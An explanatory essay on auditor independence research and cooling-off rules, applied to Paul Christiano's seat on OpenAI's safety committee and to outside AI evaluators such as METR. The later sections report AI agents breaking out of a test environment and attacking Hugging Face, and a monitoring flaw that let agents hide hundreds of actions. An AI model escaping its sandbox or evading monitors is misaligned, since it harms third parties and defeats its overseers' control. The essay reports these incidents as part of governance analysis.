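Someone who has worked for an audit firm knows the firm, has friends there and may feel loyal to it. Going to the same university as an auditor gives no special knowledge of how the firm audits, so researchers can use school ties to study personal closeness separately from expertise.

*Do Social Ties between External Auditors and Audit Committee Members Affect Audit Quality* (He, Pittman and colleagues, 2017) studied committee members and auditors in China, where at least two named individuals must sign each listed company's audit report. The researchers could therefore match a particular auditor's biography with a particular committee member's. This was not possible in the United States at the time, because companies there did not have to disclose who had led the audit.

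In an earlier working paper, which counted only school ties, He and colleagues estimated that a tie reduced the chance of a modified audit opinion by about 33%. If 9 in 100 unconnected companies received such an opinion (an invented figure), about 6 in 100 similar companies with a tie would. The connected companies might have deserved fewer modified opinions, so He and colleagues also examined later restatements and regulatory penalties for accounting irregularities. Both pointed to worse audits where there was a tie. Investors also valued companies without ties more highly.

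The association was generally concentrated where the two people were more likely to know each other or the member had more influence over the audit. It was stronger if the connected member chaired the audit committee, had an accounting background, or had studied in the same university department or school as the auditor. Two people who studied accounting together are more likely to be friends than an accountant and an engineer from the same large university. The last two conditions overlap because a member with an accounting background is also more likely to have been in the auditor's department.

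Connected companies also paid higher audit fees, whereas American companies with affiliated former partners paid about 3% less than others. Paying more for an audit that produces fewer warnings looks like an exchange of favours, but the published article by He and colleagues calls the fee evidence only "suggestive". It also says the harms "may outweigh" the benefits, while the working paper had said that they did.

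The published article also counts professor-student ties and ties through past employment. Combining them makes the measure more relevant to a former employee of an evaluator but harder to interpret, because any differences could again reflect expertise gained in past jobs rather than the ties themselves.

A shared university may also partly indicate that the company and its auditor are local, because auditors and directors in the same city may have attended the local university. Local auditors could be more lenient because they depend on a few nearby clients, whether or not they have a friend on the committee.

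Personal ties may also matter more in China than in most places. CUHK Business School's *Guanxi and Auditing* describes weak law enforcement and an economy that relies on guanxi, or personal connections. In it, Donghui Wu, one of the researchers, attributes the results to collusion that grows out of trust. Unconscious bias would produce the same records. He and his colleagues recognised this in the working paper, where they warned that closeness could make an auditor trust the committee's information too readily.

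*Do school ties between auditors and client executives influence audit outcomes* (Guan and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar pattern in China. Auditors who had attended the same university as a client's executives gave more favourable opinions, especially to companies in financial distress. These auditors' clients were also more likely to revise their profits downwards later. Warnings about distressed companies are the most valuable to investors and the most unwelcome to managers, so it is hard to explain this leniency by saying that the auditors had better information about healthy clients.

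In a thesis at the Australian National University, Hossain found that links between audit committee members and audit partners were associated with fewer qualified opinions, and interpreted this as evidence of weaker audits. Without evidence of later corrections, fewer qualified opinions could equally mean that the accounts were better.

Closeness doesn't always go with worse judgment. In the working paper, He and colleagues cite a Korean study by Kwon and Yi in which social ties between auditors and chief executives went with better accounting. They also describe research by Engelberg and others, which found that companies whose managers had personal links to a bank's managers got cheaper loans and then performed better than other borrowers. A bank loses money when a borrower can't repay, so it has a strong reason to use its managers' friendships to learn the truth about borrowers. A committee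 member who believes a friend's weak report usually loses nothing unless the failure becomes public.

In a 2014 article, *The Audit Committee*, Bruynseels and Cardinaels examined committee members' ties to the chief executive. They separated friendship ties, such as belonging to the same clubs or charities, from ties used mainly to exchange professional advice. Where committee members had friendship ties to the chief executive, companies bought less auditing and adjusted their profits more, and auditors were less likely to warn that the company might fail or to report weak controls. They did not find the same harm with professional ties.

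The distinction matters for someone who once worked for an evaluator, because their tie begins as a professional one. It may become a friendship, particularly in a small organisation. But Bruynseels and Cardinaels studied ties to the manager whom the committee is supposed to restrain. A friend at the evaluator might lead a member to question management more, so applying the study's result to that friendship would require further evidence.

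### Evaluators who join the company they judged

A person can also move from an evaluator to the board of a company whose work they used to assess. The earlier discussion of loyalty suggested that such a member would favour the evaluator. Another possibility is that the company chose them because they had assessed it favourably.

Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy studied stock analysts who joined the boards of companies they had covered (*Hiring Cheerleaders*, 2012). Analysts publish recommendations to buy or sell a company's shares, so their opinions of the company before the appointment are on record. Analysts who later joined the board gave "buy" or "strong buy" in 82.0% of their recommendations, compared with 56.9% for other analysts. The appointed analysts were relatively poor performers, which makes it less likely that companies had chosen them for their good judgment.

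The gap of 25 percentage points could arise even if no analyst changed an opinion to get a seat. If each recommendation belongs to a different person, the board would have to be about three and a half times as likely to choose any given analyst with a favourable opinion as one without. The gap could also arise if analysts who wanted a seat became more favourable in the hope of getting one, and the board chose among them without regard to their opinions.

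Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy emphasise that the companies chose these analysts. Companies that did so were more likely to have managers on the committee that nominates directors. All the analysts counted as independent under the official definitions, which cover jobs and payments but not past opinions. A safety committee could have the same weakness. If management influences appointments, it could choose the most reassuring of several evaluators, and the new member would look both expert and independent.

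Credit analysts provide a better test of whether people become more lenient toward a future employer before they move. They work for agencies that rate how likely borrowers are to repay, and some leave to work for companies they have rated. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia compared an analyst's rating of a future employer with another agency's rating of the same company, and tracked the gap over time.

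To illustrate the comparison, suppose two agencies have long given a company the same grade. In the year before an analyst at one agency joins the company, that agency raises its grade by two steps and the other raises its grade by one. The company may have become safer, which would explain the one-step rise at both agencies. The extra step is the estimated effect of the analyst's upcoming job. If the analyst's agency had always graded the company one step higher, the gap would not have changed and the estimated effect would be zero.

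Analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they left, but Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia found no evidence that they inflated the ratings of other companies they covered. That counts against the idea that companies hire analysts who rate every company generously. It doesn't entirely rule out selection, because a company might offer a job to an analyst who had recently and sincerely become more optimistic about it than the other agency was.

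In both studies, people join a company they had evaluated, which is close to the case of an evaluator's employee joining an AI company's safety committee. But the studies measure leniency towards the company before the move, so they don't establish how these people behaved towards their former colleagues afterwards.

The hope of a later job can also encourage tougher work. DeHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal (2015) studied 336 SEC lawyers and 284 civil cases about misleading accounts, brought between 1990 and 2007. On average, lawyers who later left for private practice had enforced the law more aggressively. This favours the explanation that lawyers who want to join a private firm fight harder to show their skill, over the explanation that they go easy on defendants to please future employers.

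The future employer's interests can explain the contrast with the credit analysts. Let p be the chance of a job offer after lenient work, r the chance after tough work, and V the value of the job to the person who wants it. The expected gain from being lenient is then (p − r) × V. A company that benefits from a high credit rating may make p larger than r. A law firm that needs people who can handle difficult cases may make r larger than p, and then a more valuable job is a stronger reason to be tough.

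An evaluator's employee who wants a seat on a safety committee has an incentive to write reassuring reports if managers fill the seat and want a committee that raises few objections. The incentive is instead to find serious faults if independent directors make the choice and want someone with a record of finding them.

### Which features of a tie go with harm

Personal closeness has a worse record than shared professional background. The harm in China came from ties that included shared schooling, and Bruynseels and Cardinaels found harm mainly in friendships. Results for former employment are mixed. Menon and Williams found higher accruals, but Geiger and different co-authors found no visible harm in the two published studies. It would therefore be more useful to know whether a committee member still spends time with the people who wrote the report than to know only that the member once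 worked for the evaluator.

Who appoints an expert can matter as much as who the expert is. An expert whom managers chose for being lenient in the past is a risk even if no friendships or payments remain. The risk is much smaller if independent directors chose the same expert after he or she wrote a critical report. Most of the studies record where people used to work but not who proposed them, so they mix these cases together. Lennox and Park come closest to separating them, but they studied the choice of audit firm, not of committee members.

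A long wait between jobs can give friendships time to fade, but it can't correct a lenient report the person wrote before leaving. It may weaken the incentive to write one, since a job several years away is worth less than a job next month. Colleagues are an unreliable safeguard before the person leaves. In an experiment by Kaplan and Whitecotton, described by Geiger and colleagues, audit seniors, who work under audit managers, were generally unlikely to report a manager who was considering a job with a client while auditing it.

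When an evaluator's employee joins a company's safety committee, outsiders could apply the credit-rating method by comparing the evaluator's reports on that company from the preceding year with other evaluators' reports on the same models, and with its own reports on other companies. The method works for credit ratings because agencies grade the same borrowers on closely comparable scales. AI evaluators often run different tests with different access, so a gap between their conclusions may reflect what each was able to see.

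## Independence rules in auditing

Auditing had rules about ties between directors and companies before Enron collapsed. In 1998 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and the National Association of Securities Dealers, which then ran Nasdaq, set up a Blue Ribbon Committee on audit committees. In 1999 it recommended that larger listed companies have an audit committee of at least three directors, all independent of the company and able to read financial statements, and at least one with expertise in accounting or financial management. The exchange's current rulebook, NYSE (2026), still contains these requirements. Former audit partners are obvious candidates for the expert's seat, so the rulebook creates demand for them even though it restricts some of them.

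In 2000 the SEC relaxed one restriction on audit firms by reducing the number of former staff whose jobs at a client would make the firm lose its independence.

Enron collapsed the following year. It had hired many of its accountants from its auditor, Arthur Andersen. One was its chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, who had worked on Enron's audit. Critics saw such hires as one reason Andersen had not challenged the company harder. But Sherron Watkins, who had also worked at Andersen, warned Enron's chairman about the accounting in August 2001 and took her concerns to a former colleague at the audit firm. The case is weak evidence about audit committee members who once worked for the auditor, because Causey and Watkins were both in Enron's management and the committee's chair, Robert Jaedicke, was an accounting professor from Stanford.

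Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 206 bars a firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive, controller, chief financial officer or chief accounting officer worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the year before the current audit began. Causey joined Enron in 1991 and became chief accounting officer years later, so his earlier work at Andersen would not have disqualified the firm under section 206.

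Section 206 doesn't mention ordinary directors, but the SEC included them when it implemented the section. Rule 2-01 (SEC, 2021) applies the one-year restriction to anyone with a "financial reporting oversight role", and its first example of such a role is a member of the board.

### Banning a post, denying a label and requiring disclosure

Article 22a of the European Union's *Directive 2006/43/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), known as the Audit Directive, sets a two-year cooling-off period for the partner who led the audit of a public-interest entity, such as a listed company, bank or insurer. During that time, the partner may not join the entity's board, audit committee or senior management.

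The SEC's one-year restriction is also a cooling-off period, a term its staff use in *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence*. But the penalty falls on the audit firm, which stops counting as independent and so can't audit the company. The company can still appoint the person if it changes auditor.

Under NYSE rule 303A.02, a listed company's board can't classify a former partner of its audit firm as an independent director if the partner personally worked on the company's audit in the past three years. The former partner can usually still serve on the board, even immediately after leaving the firm, because only a majority of directors must be independent. But every member of the audit committee must be independent, so the former partner can't serve on that committee until the three-year look-back period ends.

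A company checks a cooling-off period only once, when the person takes the post, but it applies a look-back period every time it classifies its directors. Someone who joins the board a year after working on the company's audit will therefore not count as independent for the first two years, but may after that.

Nasdaq's rule 5605 has a similar look-back period, but in exceptional and limited circumstances it allows a company to put one director who fails the independence test on the audit committee for up to two years. The director must still meet the federal audit rule and may not chair the committee, and the company must explain the appointment publicly.

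Some rules require only disclosure. Under eCFR's *§ 229.407 (Item 407) Corporate governance*, companies must name their independent directors and any member of the audit, pay or nominating committee who is not independent. An investor who dislikes an appointment can then vote against the director. But "independent" means only that the director passed the exchange's test, which may not cover a tie that the investor cares about.

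### The rules compared

Outside the United States and the EU, many countries base their rules on the international ethics code for accountants, which takes effect only where national bodies adopt it. Section 524 of the code covers auditors who take jobs with clients. In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council issues an Ethical Standard for audit firms and a Corporate Governance Code for listed companies. Australia's rules are in its Corporations Act.

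The table covers people who have left the audit firm or stopped working on the audit. Current partners and employees face stricter limits.

| Rule | Post covered | Past or remaining tie | How long | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYSE 303A.02 | Director | Personally worked on this company's audit | Three years | Not independent, so not eligible for the audit committee |
| Nasdaq 5605 | Director | Worked on this company's audit | Three years | Same, with the narrow exception |
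| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 206 | Chief executive and senior finance posts | Took part in this company's audit | One year before the audit begins | The firm may not audit the company |
| SEC Rule 2-01, audit work | Director, senior executive or finance post | Member of this company's audit team | One year before the audit begins | The firm is not independent |
| SEC Rule 2-01, remaining links | Same posts, and accounting staff | Influence over the firm, capital in it or certain payments from it | As long as the link lasts | The firm is not independent |
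| EU Article 22a, key audit partners | Director, audit committee member or senior manager | Led or signed this company's audit | Two years at public-interest entities, one year elsewhere | The person may not take the post |
| EU Article 22a, other licensed auditors | Same posts | Worked directly on this company's audit | One year | The person may not take the post |
| International code, section 524 | Director, officer or senior accounting post at a public-interest entity | Key partner on this company's audit | Until the company has issued accounts for at least 12 months, audited without that partner | The firm's independence is compromised |
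| UK Ethical Standard | Director or key manager | Senior partner on this company's audit | Two years | The firm must resign |
| UK Corporate Governance Code | Non-executive director | Partner or senior employee of a firm with a material business relationship with the company | Three years | The board must explain if it still considers the director independent |
| Australian Corporations Act | Director or other officer | Partner who worked on this company's audit | Two years | The person may not take the post |

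Recent amendments have not changed the main waiting periods. The NYSE last amended its independence tests in 2013. The SEC changed several parts of Rule 2-01 in June 2021 but kept the one-year restriction. The EU amended the Audit Directive in February 2026 without changing Article 22a, which dates from 2014. The UK revised its Ethical Standard and its Corporate Governance Code in 2024.

Most of the cooling-off periods run from the person's last work on the audit, not from their departure from the firm. Under Article 22a, a partner who handed the client to a colleague two years ago can resign from the firm and join the client's audit committee the next day. The partner would have no recent work on that audit to defend, but might still be friends with the people who do it.

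The SEC's one-year waiting period can also last much longer than a year. Rule 2-01 counts back from the start of the audit for the financial year in which the person joins the company, and it treats that audit as starting the day after the company files its previous annual report. Suppose a company whose financial year is the calendar year files its annual report every 1 March. Its 2026 audit starts on 2 March 2026, and the year before that includes April 2025. If an auditor who last worked on the company's audit in April 2025 joined its board in December 2026, 20 months later, the audit firm would still lose its independence.

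Rule 2-01 exempts people who spent ten hours or less on the audit, unless they led it or carried out the final quality review. It also exempts people who join the company through a merger, and it allows an appointment in an emergency if the company's audit committee decides that the appointment is in investors' interest.

Article 22a has no general emergency exception, and the EU's highest court has interpreted it strictly. In *ECJ 24 March 2021, case C-950/19 (A)* (2021), a Finnish case, the court held that an auditor takes up a management post by signing the employment contract, even if the work has not begun. Someone who hasn't started work has little influence over the accounts, so the ruling makes most sense as protection against auditors going easy on a future employer, or appearing to. The headnote in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Urteil des Gerichtshofs (Fünfte Kammer)*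 lists the "external aspect" of auditor independence among the issues.

### Pensions and other remaining links

A waiting period does not address a pension that the audit firm will pay a member for life. Rule 2-01 therefore has a separate test with no time limit. If a former partner sits on a client's board, the audit firm is independent only if the partner has no influence over the firm's operations or financial policies and no capital left in the firm. Any continuing payments must be regular, fixed in dollars and unrelated to the firm's revenue or profit, and must come from a fully funded retirement plan or a similar trust.

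A retired partner who receives $100,000 a year from a fully funded plan would pass, but one who receives a small share of the firm's annual profit would fail, even 20 years after retiring. Singh blamed profit-linked pensions for the extra consulting that New Zealand audit committees bought from their members' old firms.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has an older test, which it adopted as a temporary measure. The test allows unfunded retirement benefits if the formula stays fixed and the amounts are not material to the firm. An unfunded pension of $100,000 is trivial to a firm with billions in revenue, so it could pass this test and fail the SEC's. The test also bars the former partner from taking part, or appearing to take part, in the firm's activities. This covers more than the financial relationship, but a retired partner could still stay close to former colleagues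 without breaking the rule.

### A partner who left 30 months ago

Suppose Anna and Ben retired from the same audit firm on the same day 30 months ago. Anna was a partner and never worked on the audit of a particular listed company, which Ben led until he retired. The firm still audits the company, which is considering both of them for its audit committee. Neither receives payments that would break the SEC's rule.

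| Rule | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE and Nasdaq | May join | Must wait six more months |
| SEC Rule 2-01 | May join | May join |
| EU Article 22a | May join | May join |
| International code | May join | May join |
| UK Ethical Standard | May join | May join |
| UK Corporate Governance Code | May join, but the board may have to explain | Same |
| Australian Corporations Act | May join, unless another former partner is already an officer | Same |

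The exchanges' rules treat Anna and Ben differently because only Ben worked on the company's audit. The EU and SEC rules would have restricted Ben earlier, but their restriction periods are shorter and have ended. The UK code treats Anna and Ben the same because its test is the firm's business relationship with the company, regardless of who did the work. If that relationship is material and the board considers either of them independent, it has to explain why.

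Australia's condition about another former partner comes from a separate rule that limits how many people from one audit firm can become officers of its client within five years of leaving. Anna could therefore be acceptable as the only former partner but not as the second. Parliament added this rule after the collapse of the insurer HIH. It addresses a risk that the other rules in the table don't cover, because they apply to each person separately.

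Anna would also have failed an earlier version of the NYSE test. CCBJ's *NYSE Corporate Governance Requirements Finalized* reports that the exchange once required a three-year wait for anyone who had been affiliated with the company's auditor, whether or not they had worked on the audit. According to the SEC, the exchange proposed in 2004 to align this test more closely with those of other markets (notice in Federal Register, November 2004). The current version adds the condition that the person worked on the company's audit.

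This change affects how to read the American company data. For most of the period that Christensen and colleagues studied, a former partner like Anna could have joined an NYSE audit committee without waiting three years. The sample may therefore include more people who had recently left the firm than it would have if everyone had been required to wait three years. To find out, researchers would need each member's retirement date and audit assignments.

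Neither version of the NYSE rule directly addresses whether Anna would go easy on her old firm. She must pass the specific tests, and the board must decide that she has no material relationship with the listed company. The NYSE says in its commentary that "the concern is independence from management", and her friends at the audit firm are not the company's managers. The rule also covers immediate family, including in-laws and anyone who shares the director's home, but not a close friend who runs the audit.

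The SEC and EU rules are meant instead to protect the auditor's judgment from the client. The European Union lists five threats to that judgment: self-review, self-interest, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. A former partner of the audit firm who sits on the client's audit committee could create a familiarity threat if the auditor's staff defer to them. The rules may also reduce the committee member's leniency towards the auditor, but nobody designed the length of the waiting period for that purpose.

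### How long the wait should be

Regulators have set periods of one, two and three years to address similar concerns. The NYSE first proposed a five-year look-back for its post-Enron standards, then shortened it to three. FindLaw's *SEC Expected to Approve Final NYSE Corporate Governance Listing Standards* reported that a one-year look-back would apply at first, and the full three years a year later. These changes seem to reflect compromise more than evidence that loyalty ends after three years.

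There are still good reasons to require some wait. A delay weakens the incentive to go easy on a future employer and makes it more likely that someone else will audit the company before the former partner starts to oversee the work. Section 524 explicitly requires a set of accounts, covering at least 12 months, that the partner did not help to audit. The old audit plan also becomes less useful during the wait, and some of the partner's former colleagues move to other clients.

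Waiting periods are also easy to enforce because a regulator can check when someone last worked on an audit. Lingering loyalty to the firm is harder to check. Investors may also trust an audit more if the person who led it doesn't immediately join the client. European Union research lists stronger auditor independence among the four objectives of the 2014 reform. The appearance of independence may be the strongest reason for a long wait if time makes little difference to independence in fact, as Iyer and Raghunandan's survey tentatively suggested.

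The main objection to a waiting period is that it removes useful expertise. A newly retired partner knows the current accounting rules and how auditors are applying them, but that knowledge is less valuable after three years. Naiker and Sharma, and later Christensen and colleagues, found no visible harm from affiliation and questioned the three-year wait.

Independence rules can also reduce a company's choice of auditor. Suppose only four firms are large enough to audit a multinational. One is designing the company's accounting software, another has a former partner on the company's board with a profit-linked pension, and a third is the current auditor. If the company wants to change auditor, only the fourth is available. *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (Ho, 2026) reports Kurt Hohl's account of meeting a company's chairman and an audit committee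 member who said that independence restrictions had left them with no choice of auditor. Hohl was speaking about independence rules in general, so his example doesn't show how much of the problem comes from limits on former partners.

The current NYSE rule probably causes only a small loss of expertise. If the Big Four had equal numbers of recently retired partners, excluding everyone from the current auditor would remove a quarter of them, but the exchange excludes only the much smaller group who worked on the company's own audit. The company can still appoint someone like Anna, choose a former partner of another firm, or hire Ben to advise the committee until he qualifies. A small company in a specialised industry may have fewer alternatives, particularly if one audit firm has most of the experts.

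The company data are also weak evidence against making people like Ben wait, because the data don't identify which members had led the company's own audit. It is reasonable to keep such a person off the committee until other people have reviewed the accounts they approved. For someone who never worked on the audit, the case for a wait depends more on friendship, loyalty and appearance, and a short wait would do little about friendship or loyalty. The SEC's limits on payments are easier to justify for both kinds of member, because the financial interest lasts as long as the payments do.

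The 2004 change to the NYSE test could help settle the argument. Researchers could take former partners who had never worked on the client's audit and compare those who joined its audit committee within three years of leaving the firm with similar people who joined later. If companies with early joiners had more restatements, the exchange would have a reason to restore the broader waiting period. Otherwise, the narrower test would look sufficient for people like Anna, though the comparison would provide no evidence about Ben.

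American regulators are now reviewing the independence rules. Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, said in December 2025 that he had no immediate plans for new rules, and told a conference in June 2026 that claims of a plan to weaken the existing ones were false. He said his office is updating its guidance and looking at whether the framework suits a market in which private equity firms are buying into audit firms. Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026) reports that he also said the audit board could revise or rescind its temporary ethics rules because they conflict with newer requirements. The Dig's *Auditor independence* interprets the review as another attempt to relax the rules, and quotes the investor advocate Barbara Roper, who said in 2020 that audit firms had repeatedly failed to stay independent.

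## The record at AI companies

The audit rules do not apply to someone who leaves an AI evaluator and joins the safety committee of a company the evaluator tests. For example, Paul Christiano, a former adviser and board member of METR, joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. Two months later, OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors. How much his tie to METR could matter depends on what the committee can decide and what it can read.

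### OpenAI's committee and its powers

OpenAI's board formed the committee in May 2024 with four directors as members: Bret Taylor, who chaired it, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman. They had 90 days to review the company's safety processes and make recommendations to the full board. Altman and Taylor left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter became chair. The other members were then D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who used to run the US National Security Agency. When the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment two years later, it named Kolter as chair but did not list the other members.

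The committee's present powers come from a legal settlement. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, which the nonprofit Foundation controls. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the reorganisation, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions before allowing it. One requires the corporation's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. Another confirms that the committee oversees how the corporation develops and deploys models. The committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.

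This leaves a lot to the members' judgment. A member who finds an evaluator's report unconvincing can ask for a delay without first proving that the model crossed a threshold, but members also break no rule if they trust the report too readily and let the release go ahead.

The committee has used these powers. Kolter testified in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said that on many other occasions its requests for information or data before its final review had delayed the release, and that nobody had pushed back. These requests are unusually direct evidence that the committee applies some scrutiny. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and outsiders still do not know when or why it stepped in. He also testified before Christiano's appointment, so his testimony is not evidence of how the committee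 works with Christiano on it.

All the members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the corporation. A committee without technical staff depends heavily on the members who can understand technical reports. Christiano's opinion of METR's work may therefore influence votes besides his own, because colleagues who know less about the tests have reason to defer to him.

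The committee can also ask only about matters it knows of. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but not whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. If nobody did, the committee's silence in June is not evidence that its members were lenient.

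### Christiano's ties

Christiano has worked for the company he now oversees and for more than one organisation that evaluates AI models.

| Organisation | Christiano's role | Period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Led alignment research | 2017 to 2021 |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Founder | Founded after he left OpenAI |
| METR | Technical adviser and board member | Past, with no dates on METR's profile of him |
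| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustee | Until April 2024 |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body | Senior technical adviser | Current when he joined the committee |

ARC is a nonprofit that researches how to align advanced AI with human interests. METR began there as a project called ARC Evals, according to METR's profile of Christiano. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists past evaluations going back to March 2023, with tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. METR was still part of ARC, which Christiano founded, when it first tested an OpenAI model. His tie is therefore closer than "former adviser" suggests, and arguably closer than that of an audit partner who joined a large firm long after its founders had died.

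METR's profile describes him as no longer affiliated but does not give the date he left the board or stopped advising. METR separated from ARC in late 2023, and it is very unlikely to have had its own board while it was a project inside ARC. He therefore almost certainly left METR's board less than three years before he joined OpenAI's committee. Under a look-back period like the stock exchanges', his board role would be recent enough, but it would count only if he had personally worked on METR's tests of OpenAI's models.

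Nothing in METR's profile points to a continuing role or payment, so money is a weak reason to expect leniency. METR also says that it takes no compensation for its risk assessments, although OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access to their models. A committee member who wanted to help METR could not send it fees, but could help it get deeper access. Identification with METR and friendship with its staff are more plausible concerns, though current friendships can't be inferred from a list of jobs.

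### What his recusal covers

The Foundation's announcement ends with a note that Christiano, as a senior technical adviser, will recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters as well as all model evaluations". Senior technical adviser is his title at CAISI, and the recusal applies to his work there. It could not apply to the committee, since a member who stayed out of all OpenAI-related matters would have no work to do. The note therefore does not commit him to leaving the committee room when an evaluator's report comes up.

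The recusal protects the government from OpenAI's influence. CAISI evaluates AI models from competing companies, and an OpenAI director who worked on those tests could favour OpenAI or learn about its rivals. The recusal does not stop Christiano from discussing METR's findings at OpenAI or voting on a release that depends on them. The announcement mentions ARC but not METR, and Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) does not mention METR either. He may have made a private arrangement with the other members, or they may have decided that an old advisory role did not require one.

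If CAISI tests an OpenAI model and the committee receives the results, Christiano will be judging the work of a body he still advises. Because of his recusal, he should have had no part in the test and so would not be reviewing his own work, but the people who ran it would still be his colleagues. By the usual measures, that current tie is stronger than a past role at METR.

Christiano is in one respect more independent of the company than most of his fellow directors. Nearly all of them sit on the boards of both the Foundation and the corporation, while he is only a non-voting observer on the corporation's board. The settlement with the attorneys general required at least one director besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit board by late October 2026, and Christiano's appointment seems to meet that condition.

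### METR's work at OpenAI

METR's reports on OpenAI have become more detailed as its access has grown. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since the launch of GPT-4, and it used METR's time-horizon tests for GPT-5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the finished model, a second version that OpenAI called "railfree", and the model's raw chain of thought, the text it produces while working through a problem (METR, 2026). OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk.

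METR used that questionnaire earlier in the year for a broader exercise, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each participating company shared its most capable internal model and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public information METR could publish. A safety committee would be an obvious reader for the private version, which contains information the public cannot see and covers the whole company instead of a single model.

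From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system it uses to monitor its agents. This was the first time METR's staff had worked on OpenAI's premises. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but that OpenAI accompanied them on site and its devices never left the building. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have exploited to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. METR and Redwood agreed not to independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

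A committee member could ask both management and the evaluators hard questions about this review. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not checked the fixes, so a member could press management to let them. The evaluators assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it, so a member could ask them which findings still applied when the report arrived. If a member with a tie to METR pressed only management, that would fit the pattern of going easy on the evaluator while siding with it against management, although a member with no tie could sensibly make the same request.

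The Hugging Face investigation is a better test of whether someone would challenge METR. Mother Jones reported that two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An overseer would want to know which conclusions a person had checked against the original records. An overseer who used to work at METR might be the first to ask, or might assume that former colleagues had done the checking.

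### The embedded assessments

The four agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 give outsiders longer access to the company, but each covers a limited subject. OpenAI's protocols for the assessors include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

| Assessor | What it examines | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
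| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception | It cannot publish results on models that exist only inside OpenAI |

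The committee's role is clearest for Transluce, which can bring it disputes and will give it the unredacted findings. Transluce intends to follow its six-week pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by thezvi, that assessment will last about eight weeks and include information on how test results are used in decisions to release models. The committee can delay or stop those releases, so Transluce may have to examine and report on the work of the body that settles its complaints about access.

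METR may not have the same terms as Transluce. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments include oversight and dispute resolution, so METR presumably has somewhere to take a complaint, but this does not establish that it can go directly to the committee or that the committee will read its findings in full. If METR has Transluce's terms, Christiano could help decide a dispute between OpenAI's managers and an organisation he used to advise. If its findings go to management first, he may see only what management chooses to pass on, and there will be less for his tie to METR to influence.

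METR's October proposal described a broad survey of misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what a model's developers intend. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had agreed to something "less expansive". Within that narrower scope, METR sets its own priorities and can sample the model at different points in training. The two have tentatively agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but in November they had yet to settle what it would cover. If Christiano argued for METR's broader version, that would be weak evidence of bias, though critics could call it loyalty. Many researchers with no connection to METR also make its case for access like an employee's.

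Limits on access can also weaken a finding before any committee member reads it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Boise State Public Radio reported that if an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches the team, its members must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This rule could discourage an employee with a complaint about management. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale had warned the restrictions could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions it works under, which at least gives the committee a list of gaps to raise with management.

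None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out. The committee will have to ask management that itself. The question became more urgent in November, when California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported the state's claim that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. No court has tested these allegations yet.

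### A letter about METR

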